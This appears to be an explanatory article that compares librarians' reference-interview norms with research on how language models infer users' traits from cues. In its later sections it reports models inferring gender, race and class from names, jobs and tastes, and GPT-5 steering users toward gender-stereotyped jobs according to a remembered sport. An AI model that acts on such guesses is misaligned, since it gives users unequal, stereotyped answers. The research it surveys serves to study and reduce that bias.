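# How AI assistants should infer what users need: lessons from librarians' professional norms

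## The librarian's problem and the assistant's

Reference librarians, like AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions from the public. Both mostly deal with strangers, who rarely explain themselves. For example, someone may come up to the desk or open a chat window and say, "I need something about lithium."

Plenty of people could say that. A twelve-year-old has homework on the periodic table. A man was just prescribed lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, and his sister wants to know what to watch for. An investor is looking at a mining company, and a farmer lives next to the field where the company wants to dig. An encyclopedia article would suit the twelve-year-old but be nearly useless to the others. The man with the prescription needs to know that ibuprofen can raise the lithium in his blood to a dangerous level. The investor wants this month's prices.

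The librarian first has to find out which lithium the library patron means. RUSA's *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians*, a standard from the American professional body for this work, lists other details to establish, including how recent the information must be, its format and language, what the patron already knows and how skilled they are with technology. An assistant has to work out much the same things, plus a few that arise because it writes the answer itself, such as how long the answer should be and whether to mention the ibuprofen. It also has to decide whether to ask anything at all, since it can write a fluent page about lithium in seconds whether or not the page is useful to the reader.

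Neither the librarian nor the assistant needs to know who is asking. The question "The metal or the medicine?" distinguishes what the farmer needs from what the patient needs. The patient's answer reveals little about who they are, because nurses, students and worried sisters also say "the medicine".

### The library bodies and the force of their documents

The American Library Association (ALA) is the main professional association for libraries in the United States. Its division for reference work, the Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), publishes guidelines for the reference interview, the conversation in which a librarian finds out what a patron needs to know. RUSA's board approved the current competencies in September 2025.

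ALA's Code of Ethics dates from 1939 and now has nine principles. It was amended in June 2021, according to ALA's *Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE)* page. The first principle commits librarians to "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests", and later ones cover privacy, private interests and keeping a librarian's own convictions out of the service. The Library Bill of Rights, also from 1939, has seven short articles on what a library owes the people it serves. ALA (2026) prints the current text in its policy manual. Under Article V, nobody should lose any part of the right to use a library because of "origin, age, background, or views". ALA's *New Library Bill of Rights Provision Recognizes and Defends Library Users’ Privacy* (2019) announced the addition of Article VII, on privacy.

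The articles are general, so ALA's Council also adopts interpretations, which are policies that apply the articles to particular matters such as internet filters, children's access or privacy. ALA's *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights* lists all the interpretations, most of which were amended in 2025.

The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) offers an international code of ethics that national associations can draw on when they write their own (IFLA, 2012). By IFLA's count, associations in more than 60 countries have their own codes. The equal-service clause in IFLA's code is more specific than ALA's and explicitly mentions income, education, immigration status and political belief.

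These professional standards are mostly not law. ALA states that it does not enforce the Code. As a voluntary association that licenses nobody, it could only censure, suspend or expel a member. US antitrust law limits what it can do to anyone's membership, and it lacks the resources to investigate accusations and run hearings. Starting in 1969, a series of ALA committees did take complaints under the Library Bill of Rights, but the last ran out of money in September 1992, and ALA has not tried again. IFLA is even more relaxed, writing in its code that "Full compliance with this code is not expected."

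Some of the Code's content is binding. A library can adopt the Code as its own policy and enforce it locally. ALA's *Guidelines for Library Policies* points out that publicly funded libraries must follow the Constitution and applicable statutes. Patrons' records have the firmest protection. According to ALA's interpretation *Privacy*, 48 states protect their confidentiality by law, and the attorneys general of the other two have issued opinions recognising it. How a librarian questions a patron is mostly a matter of training, local policy and conscience.

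Librarians often fall short of these standards, as one would expect when there is little enforcement. Their practice therefore can't show that the norms work. The documents do offer designers decades of thought by a profession that had to serve strangers fairly while more people waited, though they were written for library workers. RUSA's competencies mention chatbots and AI tools, but as service models that a library might consider alongside the reference desk. Turning the documents into rules about what an assistant may infer from its users is extrapolation, and no library body has authorized it.

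### What a user model is

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions on a very large body of text. Further training turns the model into an assistant, which answers a question where the original model might just continue the text. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the assistant. The activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, differ from one conversation to another.

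Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out the arithmetic for the usual design, the transformer. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. An attention block brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), does further computation on the result. Both add their output to a running total:

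new total = old total + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token. So anything about the person typing that affects the reply has to pass through the numbers in that total. None of them has a label like "age" or "occupation", and finding which combinations track such things takes research.

A user model is whatever an assistant represents about the person talking to it. It can be in the activations, in the conversation itself (the user mentioned a daughter ten messages ago), or in memory, which is information the assistant keeps between conversations. Memory typically reaches the model as more text. Experimenters imitate it by putting a short note before the request that gives, for example, the user's name.

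A user model can be wrong, and *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this central to its definition. It studies who the model "believes" the user to be, which need not be who the user is. The researchers give the model a conversation and then a multiple-choice question about the user, such as one about education. They record the probability the model gives to each option and average over several orderings of the options so that position does not distort the result. Saying that the model believes its user has a degree means only that this option gets the most probability.

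People can therefore object to a user model either because it is wrong or because it contains correct information that was none of the assistant's business. Improving the model's accuracy addresses only the first objection.

### Guesses about the need and guesses about the person

Suppose the person who wrote about lithium adds that the appointment is tomorrow and that the leaflet makes no sense, and signs the message "Maria".

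A need inference is a guess about the purpose, depth, format or urgency of a request. An assistant might guess that Maria means the medicine, that she wants a short explanation in plain words, and that she needs it today. A trait inference is a guess about who the person is. From the same few lines, an assistant might guess that Maria is a woman, that she has bipolar disorder, and that she grew up speaking Spanish.

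Maria may be a nurse's aide from Ohio who speaks no Spanish and is taking her father to his appointment. In that case, two of the three inferences about her traits are false, but all three about her needs still hold. The inferences about her needs stay close to her request, and she can correct them in a few words if they are wrong, whereas she may never find out what the assistant inferred about her traits.

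The boundary between need and trait inferences is not always this clear. RUSA's list of things to establish includes what a patron already knows, which looks like a fact about the person. The content of the guess helps distinguish the two. "This answer should not assume any chemistry" is a need inference, while "this person left school early" is a trait inference. An assistant can infer the need from the trait without showing that step in its reply.

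Trait inferences start from cues, which are details that can be used to guess a trait. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares three such cues (first names, dialect and earlier conversations) with explicit descriptions of the user's race and gender. A stated fact is something the user has said about themselves. If Maria writes that she has bipolar disorder, the assistant doesn't need to guess, and using what she wrote is different from inferring the disorder from her question.

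Guessing and acting on the guess are also separate steps, though the research literature tends to treat them as one. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), which examines whether ChatGPT's answers vary with the political orientation it infers, describes implicit personalization as a model deducing a user's background from nuances in the prompt and then modifying its response. Acting on an inference means letting a guess change the content, quality, tone or availability of an answer, and an assistant could in principle make the guess without changing the answer. In practice the two steps can be closely linked. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. A signal in the activations tracked the shift in the models' recommendations, with correlations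 as high as 0.87. The link may be much weaker in other cases, but it gives designers a reason to care about the guess as well as the answer.

RUSA expects librarians to analyse their community's demographics when they plan services, so a library in a Vietnamese neighbourhood has good reason to buy Vietnamese books. This is very different from profiling, which means building or using a picture of a person from their behaviour or group beyond what the service they asked for requires. A librarian can buy the books without guessing which language any particular patron reads at home.

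### Where the desk and the assistant differ

Five differences decide how much of the library's practice carries over.

- A librarian at a desk serves one patron at a time, or a small group, and the colleague on the next shift has different habits. A single language model holds a great many conversations at once, and the same weights produce every answer.
- Libraries try to forget. ALA treats reference questions as confidential and wants libraries to keep data for the minimum time necessary, though of course a librarian remembers the regulars. Some assistants store information about a user on purpose, for use in later conversations. Researchers already test memory as a variable in its own right: *The Personalization Trap* (2025) put 15 models through a test of emotional understanding with and without a user profile.
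- Companies run most of the widely used assistants and need to earn money from them. The Code of Ethics bars librarians from advancing private interests at patrons' expense, and IFLA (2015), in a statement on privacy, counted routine data collection by commercial internet services among the conditions that libraries have to cope with. Libraries are not sealed off from commerce, since they buy software and databases from vendors who may handle patrons' data.
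- The librarian at the desk can see and hear the patron, and will notice a rough age, an accent or a worried look without trying to. In a typed conversation an assistant has only the text and whatever is in memory. Librarians who answer by email or chat are in much the same position, and a user who speaks to an assistant aloud gives it a voice to go on.
- RUSA defines reference librarians as people who "assist, advise, and instruct" others in getting at recorded knowledge. They mostly point to sources that somebody else wrote. A librarian who misjudges a patron may hand over the wrong book, but the book reads the same for whoever opens it. An assistant composes a new text for each user, so a guess about the user can change the wording, the facts it includes and the facts it leaves out, and the user has no other copy to compare it with.

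## How a librarian finds out what someone needs

Library patrons often begin with a broad request, such as "I need something about lithium." In *Oranges and peaches*, an article about misunderstandings at reference desks, Dewdney and Michell (1996) cite earlier studies suggesting that about half of patrons' first questions need an interview before a librarian can answer them. In *User revealment*, Nordlie compared the first queries people typed into online search systems with the first questions patrons asked librarians, and found that both were too general for what the person wanted. The searches that involved a librarian succeeded far more often. Some of that difference must come from librarians' knowledge of the sources, but librarians also ask patrons questions in return.

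### The steps of the interview

Librarians learn the reference interview as a series of steps, but in practice they move back and forth between them. The current professional version of these steps is RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers* (2023). A Chinese-language library blog reprints the English wording with a translation in *RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版* (2024).

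1. The librarian welcomes the patron, which means putting other work aside and offering a greeting. Dewdney and Michell point out that an opening question is partly a way of making contact. Someone who asks where the chemistry books are also wants to know whether this is the right place and whether the librarian is willing to help, so it's too early to take the words literally.
2. The librarian lets the patron finish. One librarian, who had spent the day clearing out the sports section, heard a request for books on "soccer tees". He was ready to fetch books on soccer when the patron added "the Greek philosopher".
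3. The librarian asks open questions, which nobody can answer with yes or no. "Please tell me more about your topic" is an example from RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022), a public draft of the current document. A librarian can ask this while knowing nothing about the subject, as Le Moyne College Library's *Reference interview* guide notes.
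4. The librarian asks closed questions, such as "Do you need current or historical information?" These come later because they offer only the answers the librarian has already thought of. A farmer worried about his well can answer "The metal or the medicine?" truthfully and still go home with a chemistry book.
5. The librarian restates the request and asks whether that's right. A patron who hears "So, house plans?" can say "No, house plants" before anyone has wasted time.
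6. The two of them search together. The librarian asks what the patron has already tried, shares the screen, explains the choice of sources and search terms, and offers the patron the chance to do the searching.
7. The librarian checks that the patron has what they need, for example with "Does this completely answer your question?" Dewdney and Michell think this may be the most important skill of all, because it can catch a misunderstanding that survived every earlier step.

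Open questions can also repair a mistake that neither person suspects. Suppose a patron asks for statistics on whales and the librarian hears "Wales". If the librarian just points to a shelf, it will be the wrong one. A friendly "Oh, are you going on a trip to Wales?" might reveal the mistake. But "What kind of statistics about Wales would you like?" almost always will, because the patron will answer that they want to know how many whales there are.

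The wrong guesses in Dewdney and Michell's collection often had more to do with the librarian than with the patron. A librarian who was writing a proposal for a UNIX computer system heard "eunuchs" as "UNIX". Such errors can inconvenience patrons. An elderly woman who had trouble walking asked for "the globe", meaning a globe, and the librarian sent her to another floor to find the newspaper *The Globe*.

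Most of these stories are librarians' own recollections, and Dewdney and Michell collected them because something had gone wrong. They are good evidence of how misunderstandings happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

### "Oranges and Peaches"

The article takes its title from a story in an internet newsgroup for reference librarians. An undergraduate, upset that the undergraduate desk hadn't been able to help him, went to the graduate desk of a university library and asked for a book called *Oranges and Peaches*. The librarian couldn't find the title in the catalogue and asked for the author. The student found a scrap of paper in his backpack with the answer, "Charles somebody". The librarian apologised, said a first name wasn't enough, and told him to get the surname from his instructor.

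At this the student lost his temper and asked what kind of library this was. He said the teaching assistant had sworn there would be hundreds of copies, and the professor had called the book the "Bible of evolution". The librarian then asked whether he meant *On the Origin of Species* by Charles Darwin, and he did.

The librarian was patient and polite, but both questions were closed and asked for details needed to search the catalogue, first a title and then an author. The student had misheard the title and had nothing better to give. Restating the request would have failed too, since he would have confirmed that he wanted *Oranges and Peaches*. The useful information came out by accident, because he was angry enough to keep talking. Another student might have left believing that the library didn't own the book.

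For secondhand errors like this one, Dewdney and Michell recommend asking "How did you hear about it?" They describe a library technician whose patron wanted information on "Dart's Child". She asked what that was, and the patron replied, "I don't know. If I did, I wouldn't be asking you, would I?" She then asked where the phrase had come up, and the patron said in a lecture. With that context, she tried a social sciences encyclopedia and found the Taung child, a fossil, in the entry for the palaeoanthropologist Raymond Dart.

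The librarian still has to recognise the clue. *Module 3* of the Ohio Library Council's training course says that good interview technique can matter much more than the size of the collection or the staff's education and experience. That seems too strong for this case. Asking "How did you hear about it?" would have brought out the phrase "the Bible of evolution" several minutes sooner, but the phrase would not have helped a librarian who had never heard of Darwin.

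The librarian needed to know where the title had come from. Knowing the student's age, background and temperament didn't help.

### Taylor's four levels and five filters

The standard account of why first questions are so poor dates from 1968. Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, described four levels through which a question passes. The sister of the man who has just started taking lithium might go through them like this:

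- The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that she probably couldn't put into words. Something about her brother seems off.
- The conscious need is a rambling description in her own head. His hands shake and he's always thirsty, and maybe it's the tablets, or maybe he's just tired.
- The formalized need is a clear question: "Which side effects of lithium mean that he should see a doctor?"
- The compromised need is the question she actually puts to the librarian, after adjusting it to what she thinks a library can deliver: "Where are the books on drugs?"

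The librarian's job is to work back from the compromised need to the formalized one, and to the conscious one if possible, and then to turn the result into a search. Taylor contrasted this with treating a request as a command, which assumes that the person already knows what will satisfy them. Unlike a card catalogue, an assistant can accept the sister's ramble, but she has to know that and make the effort to type it.

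Taylor also interviewed librarians in specialist libraries, for an hour or more each, about what they tried to learn from the people they served. He grouped their answers into five "filters": the subject, the person's objective and motivation, their personal characteristics, how the request fits the way the library organises its files, and what kind of answer the person will accept.

He considered motive "probably the most critical" of these. People who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it, and the explanation may change the request completely. One inquirer asked only whether a certain place existed, but needed a search for information on rat repellents. Another asked for an address from a directory, but needed a search on moulds.

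Under the filter for personal characteristics, Taylor's librarians wanted to know a person's status in the organisation, their background, whether they had used the library before and how critically they thought. One librarian asked unfamiliar inquirers which group they worked in and who led it, and paid attention to whether they seemed at ease. The founding text of the reference interview therefore tells librarians to form a picture of the person as well as the request, which makes it awkward to cite librarians as an authority for ignoring who is asking.

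How much this supports trait inference by an assistant depends a lot on the setting. Taylor chose specialist librarians because they dealt with substantive questions from motivated people. Many served colleagues they had known for years, and could walk down the corridor to ask what the work was for. They learned a colleague's position by asking or from long acquaintance, and the colleague could correct them. An assistant that guesses a stranger's education from their spelling has none of this to rely on.

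Taylor wanted the personal details mainly for what they showed about the need, such as its urgency or the right level for the discussion. A patron can usually state those directly. One librarian's example was "I need this in 30 minutes", from which a librarian can choose the form of the answer without knowing the patron's rank. Rank can even be misleading, as when a vice president sent a highly competent researcher to another librarian as a messenger. An answer that suited the researcher might have been useless to the vice president, who needed the information. People often ask AI assistants questions on behalf of parents, children and bosses too.

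Taylor also thought a program like ELIZA, an early chatbot, could prompt people with the question "What do you intend to do with this information?" The program couldn't do much with the reply, but being asked might force people to think about their question. He saw little use for a person's background or status when they were searching without a librarian, except perhaps to decide how sophisticated the answer should be. That exception is a large one for an AI assistant, because the level of an answer is one of the things most likely to change when a model guesses who is reading.

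The evidence behind this is thin. Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, reviewed Taylor's paper as a classic of the field and found no explanation of how he chose the librarians he interviewed or analysed what they told him. Taylor took the four levels from his own earlier work, not from the interviews, and in that work he credited them partly to another author. They are a helpful way to think about a question, but designers shouldn't treat them as a finding about how minds work.

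### Neutral questions and the trouble with "why"

If motive matters so much, the obvious step is to ask about it. One of Taylor's librarians said that you can never be sure what a person wants "unless you are sure what the why is".

Librarians are often advised not to ask "Why do you want this information?" *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview* (Dewdney and Michell, 1997) explains that patrons can hear "why" as either a request for helpful detail or a demand for justification. A patron who hears a demand may give a useless or even hostile answer. The librarian's position makes this second reading more likely. A teenager who asks for a book on contraception and hears "Why do you want it?" can reasonably wonder whether the librarian will withhold the book if they give the wrong answer.

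This problem was easy to miss in the company libraries Taylor wrote about, where everyone works for the same employer and the reason for a request is usually a project. In a public library, the reason may be something private, such as a divorce.

Dewdney and Michell suggested two remedies. One is to give the question some context, so that the patron can see what it is for. A librarian might say, "Some of our books on lithium are for doctors and some are for patients. What are you hoping to do with it?" The other remedy is neutral questioning, the subject of Dervin and Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral questioning*. A neutral question asks about one of three things:

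- The situation is what gave rise to the need. "How did this come up?" would have got the student to his professor's lecture at once.
- The gap is what the person is missing or can't make sense of. A librarian might ask someone with a medicine leaflet, "Which part isn't clear?"
- The use is what the person hopes to do with the answer. Radford and Connaway (2007), in *Are We Getting Warmer?*, a study of how librarians clarify questions in chat, give the example "How are you hoping to use this information?"

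Neutral questions are open-ended but more directed than "Tell me more". As Lin (2010) describes in *Neutral Questioning*, patrons express their need freely while the librarian keeps control of the conversation by steering it towards those three topics. This makes the technique attractive for an assistant, which might otherwise have to choose between a vague invitation and a questionnaire.

Asking patrons how they will use information is partly just a gentler way of asking why they want it. If the reason is painful or embarrassing, the question still touches on it, and the answer may well disclose a trait, as when the sister explains that her brother has bipolar disorder. But a question about use gives the patron much more choice about what to reveal. "I want to know what to watch for" answers it completely without mentioning a diagnosis or a relative, and gives the librarian a stated fact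 rather than a guess. The wording helps only if the patron can decline to answer and still get the book, because otherwise the question is a demand for justification, however gently the librarian phrases it.

### The 2023 guidelines

RUSA's guidelines began with a committee that the president of its predecessor division set up in 1992. The board approved the first version in 1996, and revisions followed in 2004, 2013 and 2023. According to the history in the 2022 draft, the committee looked for observable behaviour associated with patrons' positive perceptions of the service. That focus on perceptions matters for the evidence on whether interviews work, because a patron can be pleased with a wrong answer.

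The 2023 version has six parts: inclusion, approachability, engagement, searching, evaluation and closure. RUSA still lists it as current and intends it to be used alongside the 2025 competencies, which include the list of needs to establish. Most of the steps of the interview are in the parts on engagement, searching and closure. The introduction to engagement gives a more social explanation of the compromised need than Taylor's. People may limit a question to what they expect the staff can handle, what they don't mind telling a stranger, or what they can put into words at the time.

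The most important line for an assistant in the 2023 guidelines is under inclusion: a library worker "Engages with people on their own terms and without assumptions." This wording covers assumptions of every kind, so it is broader than the 2022 draft's "Treats each person as an individual, rather than a representative of a group". Under the next point, library workers should reflect on their own implicit biases and how these might affect the interview.

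Taken literally, the guidance against making assumptions is too broad, because nobody can answer a question without assuming something, if only that the patron wants the answer in the language they asked in. The rest of the document suggests a more practical reading, that a librarian may have a hunch but has to turn it into a question before relying on it. Librarians restate the question and ask for confirmation, which would make no sense if they weren't allowed to guess. They also help the patron decide whether the results are in an appropriate language, format or level of literacy, which leaves the judgment with the patron. This is an interpretation, and RUSA has not spelled it out.

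RUSA also wants library workers to understand cultural and generational differences in communication, such as what eye contact means to different people. This knowledge about groups is compatible with having no assumptions, because its purpose is to stop a librarian from misreading someone. A librarian who knows that avoiding eye contact can be a mark of respect has less reason to assume that the patron is shifty or bored.

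Some librarians think the traditional interview pays too little attention to who people are. An article in C&RL News (2026), a magazine for academic librarians, argues that traditional reference service can miss trauma and cultural context, and can unintentionally perpetuate exclusion. In Information Today, a trade publication, another librarian warns that staff who hear the same questions every day start to presume what people need, and that good service has to treat them as individuals. These librarians disagree with the traditional approach about emphasis, but a librarian can give people room to mention their circumstances, and neither complaint justifies guessing those circumstances from an accent or a name.

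### Whether the interview works

Researchers have tested librarians by sending people to pose as ordinary patrons and ask factual questions whose answers the researchers already knew. The librarians answered only about 55% of the questions correctly. Peter Hernon and Charles McClure named this result, the best known in the field, "the 55% rule" in *Unobtrusive Reference Testing* (1986).

Andrew Hubbertz, in *The Design and Interpretation of Unobtrusive Evaluations* (2005), argued that people had misread the results of unobtrusive tests of library reference service. Testers have reason to leave out questions that every library would get right or every library would get wrong, because those questions don't help compare libraries. The remaining questions are of middling difficulty, so the average score lands near the middle whatever the quality of the service. Such a test can rank libraries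 if they all get the same questions, but it can't show how often an ordinary patron gets a wrong answer. Tests of AI assistants on hand-picked hard cases have the same problem.

Transcripts of real conversations avoid it. vanDuinkerken, Stephens and MacDonald (2009), in *The Chat Reference Interview*, examined 1,435 chat conversations from one semester in 2006 at the libraries of Texas A&M University. Three investigators coded each transcript for the behaviour in the RUSA guidelines of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Leaving out the transcripts in which a behaviour didn't apply, their counts give these shares:

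| What the librarian did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Was cordial and encouraging | 98% |
| Tried to identify the goal of the research | 71% |
| Asked closed questions to refine the request | 57% |
| Asked open questions | 50% |
| Asked at the end whether the question was fully answered | 39% |
| Asked what the patron had already tried | 29% |
| Restated the question | 15% |

(In their text the researchers give lower figures for restating, 10%, and for the final check, 31%.)

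The librarians were nearly always pleasant but often skipped the questioning. Yet 82% of the conversations showed evidence that the patron had found what they needed, which counts against the view that the full interview is essential. The librarian asked no open question in 559 conversations where one would have applied. Only about 258 of all the conversations lacked evidence of success, so even if every one of those was among the 559, at least 301 of the 559 (54%) still showed evidence of success. By the same calculation, so did at least 77% of the conversations in which the librarian skipped restating.

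vanDuinkerken and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. Many people came to the chat with simple requests, such as how to open a particular database, and an interview about that would be a nuisance. By their count 805 of the patrons indicated that they were in a hurry. Typing also takes much longer than talking. The researchers concluded that RUSA's guidelines weren't realistic for chat and that chat needed a standard of its own. All this fits the older estimate that only about half of opening questions need an interview in the first place.

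The 82% figure is weaker than it looks, because the investigators coded success from patrons' remarks, such as "this is exactly what I needed", and didn't check whether the answers were right. They also don't report whether patrons were satisfied more often when the librarian asked questions. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, since librarians presumably ask more questions when a request is difficult.

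People can seem satisfied with a reference service even when they don't get a correct answer. vanDuinkerken and colleagues also summarise a study in which librarians reviewed transcripts of 428 chats from a statewide service in North Carolina. The reviewers judged that nearly 80% of the questions got a correct, though not always complete, answer, but they found strong evidence of dissatisfaction in only 2.8% of the conversations. Most of the people who didn't get a correct answer seem not to have complained, and they may not have known that they hadn't got one.

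Other research on satisfaction gives the interview some support, though mostly for its gentler parts. In *The Application of RUSA Standards to the Virtual Reference Interview*, Trott and Schwartz report a review of 15 years of research on chat reference, which found that patrons were significantly more satisfied when librarians used their name, listened carefully, searched with or for them, gave them pointers, asked whether the answer was complete and invited them back. Open questions aren't on that list. Part of the link may also arise because satisfied patrons make it easier for a librarian to be attentive.

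Given the Texas result, librarians shouldn't interview every patron, but they may still have reason to interview some. Someone who wants to open a database should get the link. Questions are worth the delay when a request could mean several things, especially when the patron couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. For example, the man with the lithium prescription wouldn't know that a page was incomplete if it left out ibuprofen. Being in a hurry is a much better reason to skip the open questions than to skip the final check, which takes one line of typing and comes after the patron has the answer.

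## What language models infer about their users

Language models learn by predicting the next word, and the next word depends partly on who is writing. A message that opens "my husband and I" will continue differently from one that opens "my mum says I can't", so a model that infers things about the author predicts better.

Researchers first tested what models can infer about people by asking them to guess. Staab and colleagues did this with Reddit posts in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) and found that larger models guessed better. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 experiment, gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words of a dating profile at a time. The model got the author's gender right 86% of the time, ethnicity 82% and college education 79%. It got sexual orientation right only 67% of the time, whereas answering "straight" for everyone would have scored 93%.

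People rarely ask an assistant to guess their gender, though. They ask about lithium or a job offer, and researchers have to look at the model's activations to learn whether it is also guessing their gender.

### How researchers find a trait inside a model

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a trait from the activations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, used probes on four models whose weights anyone can download: Magistral from France, Qwen3 from China, and GPT-OSS and the much smaller OLMo2 from the United States. They studied gender, race and class, with two values for each (male or female, Black or White, rich or poor). Their procedure had five steps:

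1. They wrote 2,500 messages from imaginary users who state their traits, such as "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". The neighbour is there so that the probe learns to tell the user apart from other people in the message. Another 500 messages, all ordinary factual or programming questions, disclosed nothing.
2. They ran each message through the model and recorded the activations at the last token, layer by layer. In GPT-OSS this gives a list of 2,880 numbers for each layer.
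3. They trained a probe for each trait and layer, and kept the layer where the probes did best on messages they hadn't seen.
4. They gave the model messages with only an indirect cue, such as "Good to meet you - my name's Jamal", and checked what the same probes read.
5. They altered the activations while the model was writing, to see whether its output changed.

The probe itself is a short formula. For gender, it is:

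probability that the user is a woman = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights that the probe learns, one per activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further h lies along it, the higher the probability the probe gives that the user is a woman.

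Step five, called steering, pushes the activations along such a direction:

new h = h + α × v

The direction for the trait is v, and α sets how hard to push and which way. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had the model guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. As they pushed harder along the race direction, its answers moved from one country to the other. Pushing along the gender direction changed whether the model guessed the user's name was Luna or Max.

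Steering is necessary because a probe may find information that the model never uses. A probe also learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the intended trait. In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), researchers trained a probe to recognise White patients from indirect cues, and it picked up associations with Russia and Eastern Europe because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the data. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open models, with evidence that these help determine the answers. They too warn that confounding variables make the analysis delicate.

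Steering has its own problems. It may decide between Luna and Max but not change an answer about tax, where the user's gender is less relevant. It is also imprecise. When Holmov and colleagues steered one trait in Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, its multiple-choice answers about that trait flipped 78% of the time, but its answers about the other 12 traits also flipped 37% of the time.

### Names, jobs and sports

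Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored their probes by AUC, which for gender is the chance that the probe rates a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Unsurprisingly, the probes did well on messages that stated the traits, scoring at least 0.99 for the three larger models and 0.92 for OLMo2.

The probes also worked with indirect cues. When users gave only a name, the probes on Magistral predicted the usual gender of first names with an AUC of 0.989, and which of the two racial groups a surname is common in with an AUC of 0.984. When users mentioned only their job, the probes' readings followed US employment statistics. The table gives the rank correlation in each case, where 1 would mean that the readings put the 50 jobs in the same order as the statistics.

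| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Tastes had a similar effect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the readings with a survey in which 398 Americans placed foods, sports, clothes and other things on scales of gender, race and class. GPT-OSS ordered pairs of items the same way as the Americans about 80% of the time for gender and race, and 68% of the time for class. It rated beer as the most masculine of the foods and drinks, and salad as the most feminine.

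These associations probably come from the training text. OLMo2's training text is public, and in a sample of it, the share of women among the people described as doing each job correlated at 0.8 with the model's gender reading for that job. So the models have learned, fairly accurately, which jobs employ more women, but a guess based on a user's job can easily be wrong. If a male nurse mentions only his job, the model's gender reading for him will be much the same as for a female nurse.

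Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then tested whether such cues change the advice people get. They asked models which job in each of 200 pairs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, would suit the user. In one version the user stated their gender, and in the other the model's instructions included a memory note saying which sport the user does. They tested GPT-OSS and GPT-5, a commercial OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones.

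GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. When its memory contained a sport, it answered, choosing the male-stereotyped job in 82.7% of cases if the sport was associated with men and 62.5% if it was associated with women.

It is unclear what the second figure measures. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe it in their results as the share of male-stereotyped jobs, but in their methods and chart caption they refer to the share of stereotypical picks, which for a sport associated with women would be female-stereotyped jobs. The sport moved GPT-5's choices by about 20 percentage points on the first reading and about 45 on the second. Either would be a large effect, given margins of error of about 5 points on each figure.

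The test also made it easy for the sport to affect the answer, because the user told GPT-5 to reply with only the job that suited them and gave no other information about themselves. The sport might have much less effect in a longer conversation about someone's qualifications.

The test also can't establish that GPT-5 guessed anybody's gender. The model's weights are private, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could look only at its answers. GPT-5 may link boxing to plumbing directly, without first guessing that the user is a man. The difference matters for repairing the model, but in both cases GPT-5 points a woman who boxes towards plumbing.

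### Real conversations

Those messages were all artificial, but *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations between people and language models. The conversations came from two collections, one with 1,500 participants in 75 countries and the other with 1,220 in India and the United States. All the participants had reported their own traits. The researchers placed each conversation before a question about salary, medical care, legal matters, government benefits or politics, and compared the answers of three open models.

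The answers differed only slightly between groups. Where the gap in recommended salary was significant, the two groups furthest apart differed by $360 on average and $571 at most. On the yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was about 2.5 answers out of 50. Individual conversations made a far bigger difference, of up to $20,000 in recommended salary.

The models were also poor at working out who they were talking to. Neplenbroek and colleagues had Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, guess seven traits of the user from each conversation. It beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. On education it scored 33 out of 100, while the baseline scored 60. Probes trained on the activations of two smaller models mostly beat the baselines but were still inaccurate.

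The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice best. People who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and people who had discussed budgets or job hunting got lower ones. Some links make no obvious sense. For example, people who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

Language models can respond differently to different groups because those groups talk about different topics. Younger participants talked more about looking for work, which fits with their slightly lower salary recommendations, and this could happen without the model guessing anyone's age. But topic accounts for only part of the group differences. When the researchers added it to their statistical model, the influence of the demographic variables typically fell by about 14%, so most of the small effect remained.

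The study is an imperfect picture of ordinary use because the participants were paid, many started from a prompt the organisers had supplied, and the final questions were unrelated to what came before. Even so, its conversations are much closer to ordinary use than one in which the user states that they are White and poor and have a rich neighbour.

### How both results can be true

Language models infer a user's race much more reliably from some cues than from others. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* reports how often three models identified a user as Black from different cues when they could also answer "unknown". When a note in memory stated the user's race, two of the three models were correct over 99% of the time. From a first name, the same two were correct between 5% and 36% of the time, depending on the model and the list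 of names. From a real conversation, all three were correct less than 2% of the time.

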